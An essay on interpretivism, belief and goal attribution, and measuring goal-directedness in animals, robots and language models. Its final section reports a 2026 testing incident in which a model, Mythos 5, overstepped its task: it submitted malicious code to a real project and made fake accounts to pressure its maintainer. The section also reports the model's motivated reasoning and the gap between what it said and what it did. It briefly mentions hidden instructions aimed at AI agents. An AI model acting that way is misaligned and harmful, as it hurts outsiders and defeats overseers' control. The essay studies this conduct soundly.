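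That deals with the evidence from autism and apes but not with the vacuums, because their behaviour follows different patterns, one depending on where the dock is and the other on where it was. An interpretivist who appeals to real patterns still has to say whether having beliefs requires the second pattern or whether the first is enough.

### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

Perhaps only simple machines show one of the two patterns without the other. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a theorem that gives this idea some support. It shows how to derive an agent's model of the world from its goals and actions, whereas inverse planning infers the agent's goal. The theorem applies to any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, including goals with several steps.

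Suppose an agent can choose between two tasks. In one, a sticking door has to open at least eight times in ten pushes, and in the other it has to jam at least three times in ten. A competent agent will choose the task that is more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals roughly how often it expects the door to open. We could make this estimate more precise by changing the numbers. If an agent did well on enough such tasks, we could learn from its choices how its surroundings respond to its actions.

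This gives Dennett some support. An agent that can pursue many different goals must also carry a lot of information about the world, so its goals come with something like beliefs. But the original theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, so the agent cannot be wrong about where a marble is, as Sally is. The model that we recover covers the effects of the agent's actions, such as pushing a door, but not where a marble is while nobody is looking. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to less general agents. Even so, a vacuum with a single goal is not a general agent, and information that we can extract from an agent's choices need not be a belief that the agent would use for a new purpose.

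### Whose interpretation counts?

Critics of interpretivism object that it makes minds depend on who is looking. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes the intentional stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. The chimpanzees in Leipzig threatened a virtual monkey far more often than a virtual cube, and people with different experience see different things in the same triangles. If being an agent meant being seen as one, the cube might be an agent for a person but not for a chimpanzee.

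Interpretivists usually answer that the interpreter who matters is an ideal one. Davidson wrote of a "fully informed interpreter", and David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and wants. On this view, an actual observer can be wrong. In Edey and colleagues' experiment, non-autistic viewers often failed to see what autistic film-makers meant a triangle to be doing. An ideal interpreter would also consider the plan each film-maker had explained beforehand, and would conclude that the intention was there.

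Idealising the interpreter creates another difficulty, because someone who knew every physical fact and could calculate without limit would, like the Martians, have no need to attribute beliefs and desires. The ideal interpreter must therefore want a compact explanation as well as an accurate one, and what counts as compact may depend on the concepts one starts with. Two interpretations may also be equally good. Further information about a simple missile may never settle whether it wants engines and mistakes flares for them, or wants hot things. Dennett accepts that in such cases there is no further fact about which interpretation is right. That seems harmless for a missile and less so for a person, but a person does many more things that could favour one interpretation over the other.

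### What people ascribe to robots and chatbots

We can't learn what ordinary people think about machines from what an ideal interpreter would think. In 2019, Serena Marchesi, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues published a questionnaire called InStance to measure how far people explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms. Each of its 34 items shows photographs of the humanoid robot iCub with two explanations of what it is doing, one mechanical and one mental. In one item, the robot is either trying to cheat by looking at an opponent's cards or has briefly lost its balance. People move a slider towards the explanation they prefer, on a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental). The average among 106 adults was about 41, so they leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanations but didn't reject the mental ones.

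The questionnaire was not designed to separate goals from beliefs. "Trying to cheat" attributes a goal to the robot, but it also suggests that the robot knows the cards are hidden from it. Someone who thinks the robot has goals but no thoughts has no obvious place to put the slider.

In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found a different division in how people judge minds. They asked more than 2,000 people to compare characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, God and a robot, on 18 mental capacities. The answers varied along two main dimensions. "Experience" included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and "agency" included self-control, memory, planning and thought. People gave the robot almost no experience but a moderate amount of agency.

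The distinction between agency and experience does not match the one between goal attribution and mentalising. Agency includes both planning and thought, so the study does not show that people ascribe goals to a robot more readily than beliefs. Desire belongs to experience, which fits the two senses of "goal", since a person can accept that a robot plans without accepting that it wants anything.

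Ratings of chatbots divide in a similar way. In 2025 Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming published an experiment in which 410 people rated the mental capacities of a language model and then decided whether to change their answers to questions on its advice. Those who thought it more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who attributed more experience to it took, if anything, less. People evidently distinguish a machine's intelligence from its capacity to feel, but this result doesn't show whether they also distinguish between a machine that is trying to do something and one that believes something. To find out, researchers could show people a single piece of a machine's behaviour and ask how far the machine is trying to reach an outcome, what it believes, and what it feels.

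Answers to such questions may not be sincere attributions. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan gives the example of someone who says a phone "thinks we're in the car park". He considers this a harmless shorthand, because nobody then tells the phone to try harder. A high rating on a questionnaire might be the same kind of shorthand.

### Interpretivism and language models

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a language model is more like a library, which passes on what people have written, or like a librarian, who has something to say. A library's text can get its meaning from its human writers. But a language model can make up a new name for a new thing and then use it to refer to that thing. This is a difficulty for the library view, because no earlier writer used that name for that thing, so the reference cannot simply have come from an earlier writer. It would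 be easy to explain if the model intended the name to refer to the thing.

An interpretivist can accept this explanation without first deciding whether the model is conscious or where in its network the intention is. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, interpretivism also allows very simple systems to have beliefs. They cite John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats but thought the practice more useful for machines whose workings we cannot see. Some readers will find a thermostat's beliefs absurd and take this as an argument against interpretivism, while others will conclude that having a belief requires less than they had thought.

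It also matters which system we interpret. Shanahan explains that a language model, in the strict sense, is a function that takes in a string of words or parts of words and gives a probability for each possible next one. It does nothing until someone builds it into a chatbot or another program. Since he ties the idea of belief to behaviour, the chatbot is a better candidate for having beliefs than the function.

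*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) shows why the distinction between goals and beliefs matters in practice. A program that gives a false answer is mistaken if it believes the answer and may be lying if it does not. Knowing its goal will not always tell us which. The researchers use Dennett's standard of predictive success to decide what a system believes, but explain why this standard is harder to apply to language models than to animals. A few words of context can change what a model seems to believe. A description of a situation can also lead the model to play a role, and what it says in that role is poor evidence of what it believes.

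These difficulties also apply to attributing goals. A model that plays a villain seems to have a villain's aims until the scene ends. An interpretivist needs a pattern that persists when the context changes, and it is an open question how many of a chatbot's apparent beliefs or goals do.

### Measuring goals without beliefs

Researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal without asking what it believes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's intentional stance. In one example, a mouse in a simple maze sees cheese on the left or right and goes one way or the other, and the aim is to measure how strongly it is pursuing the cheese.

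- They suppose that the mouse values getting the cheese.
- For each level of success that a mouse could have, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence.
- They choose the level that best predicts what the mouse does and measure how much better it predicts than a coin toss.

With two options, the calculation is

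score = average of ln P(action | goal, competence) − ln ½

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Since ln ½ is −0.69, the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure only tests whether the mouse's success or failure looks accidental.

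The formula has no term for belief, but it accounts for the information that reaches the decision, such as a smell of cheese, and assumes that an agent with the goal would use that information as well as its competence allows. The two vacuum cleaners show what this leaves out. The scores below are for the goal of reaching the dock, which is always in one of two rooms.

| | Someone moves the dock before 5% of trips | Someone moves the dock before 50% of trips |
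|---|---|---|
| Beacon vacuum | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Memory vacuum | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first house, the dock is very likely to be where the memory vacuum last charged, so going there is the best it can do. In the second house, the dock is equally likely to be in either room, wherever the vacuum last charged, so an observer who knows only that its goal is to reach the dock cannot predict which way it will go. Yet the machine and its program are the same in both houses. An observer who says that it wants the dock and thinks the dock is where it last charged will predict every trip in either house.

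MacDermott and colleagues accept that changes in circumstances can alter the score without any real change in the system. They also stress that a low score means only a lack of evidence for a goal. The score depends as much on which goals we allow. If we allow any goal about the words a language model produces, a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt gets the maximum score, because we can credit it with the goal of producing exactly those words.

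In their own experiments, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. Its score fell as its moves became more random, as it should. When they enlarged the goal region, which made the task easier, the score for the official goal also fell, because success was less impressive. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares in the region, as if it wanted those squares in particular.

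Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, regard that kind of ambiguity as unavoidable, as when a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their counterexamples are too weak to support this conclusion. For instance, they object that if the maze contains no cheese, every way of moving is equally directed towards cheese. But every way of moving then scores 0, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness.

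Their case of two mice is more informative. Both can smell the cheese, and each can see which way the other goes. If the first mouse heads away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict the second mouse, we need to know what it makes of the first. Measuring its pursuit of a goal therefore requires something very like mentalising, for the same reason that a viewer of the coaxing film has to understand more than a push. The calculations involved in one agent modelling another also quickly become too demanding to carry out.

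Other researchers have included beliefs in their measures or examined a system's internal activity. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes work in which Laurent Orseau and colleagues calculated the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device", though they tested the method only in small grid worlds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with attempts to read information about goals from a model's internal activity before and after it reasons. It treats goal-directedness as the product of beliefs, planning and choosing actions. A measure without beliefs is useful for simple agents in stable surroundings, but it may miss a goal that an agent pursues using outdated information.

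### A model told that its target was real

A 2026 incident raised the question of belief in a more serious setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

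Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas". One explanation is that it wanted the data and falsely believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes an August statement in which AISI said it was not yet certain how far the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". If a false belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

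Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried this in simulated replays. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with 25 runs for each number of clarifications they tried. The model continued the attack in every run.

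The model had not simply overlooked the clarifications. When the researchers questioned it directly instead of letting it continue, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

An unchanged attack rate does not show that Mythos 5 failed to believe what it was told. A belief changes what an agent does only if something the agent wants depends on it. If we tell a burglar that a house belongs to a widow, he may believe us and break in anyway because he does not care who owns it. Mythos 5 may likewise have believed that the maintainer was real and given this no weight against getting the data.

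The model's answers also do not establish what it believed while it was attacking. In many runs its reasoning did not mention possible harm. In others it argued that the maintainer was simulated, often for bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. All the arguments that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the task.

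If they are right, the usual model of an agent needs changing. In inverse planning, an agent's belief depends only on its situation, written P(belief | world). In motivated reasoning, the goal also affects the belief, so the term becomes P(belief | world, goal). An observer can no longer treat the belief as an independent explanation of the action. For example, "it concluded that the maintainer was simulated because it was going to attack" may be more accurate than "it attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated".

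An interpretivist could also deny that the model had a single belief about whether the maintainer was real. The best interpretation of its answers may be that it took the maintainer to be real, while the best interpretation of its actions may be that it did not, or that the question played no part in what it did. Apes and young children also seem to understand false beliefs on some measures and not on others. The models' answers depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said a real person would be harmed. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

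The maintainer in the replays was simulated, so a model that noticed this would have been right to disbelieve the clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. In a separate evaluation with 100 invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10 per cent, and the researchers do not think awareness of the simulation undermines their main findings about Mythos 5.

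In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. When it stopped short, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to get an email account. Its behaviour changed in response to information about what would work and to an explicit ban, but not to information about who would be hurt. The experiment therefore suggests that the model gave little weight to harm, but it is poor evidence that the model has no beliefs.

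Researchers could test whether Mythos 5 takes its target to be a person or a program by making its success depend on choosing the right method for each. A human maintainer might give way to complaints from several apparent users, whereas an AI agent might obey instructions hidden in a comment. Mythos 5 used both methods in the original incident. Suppose it chose the complaints when told that the maintainer was a person, and the hidden instructions when told that the maintainer was a program. We could then explain the choice by what it believed about the maintainer, even if it attacked every time.
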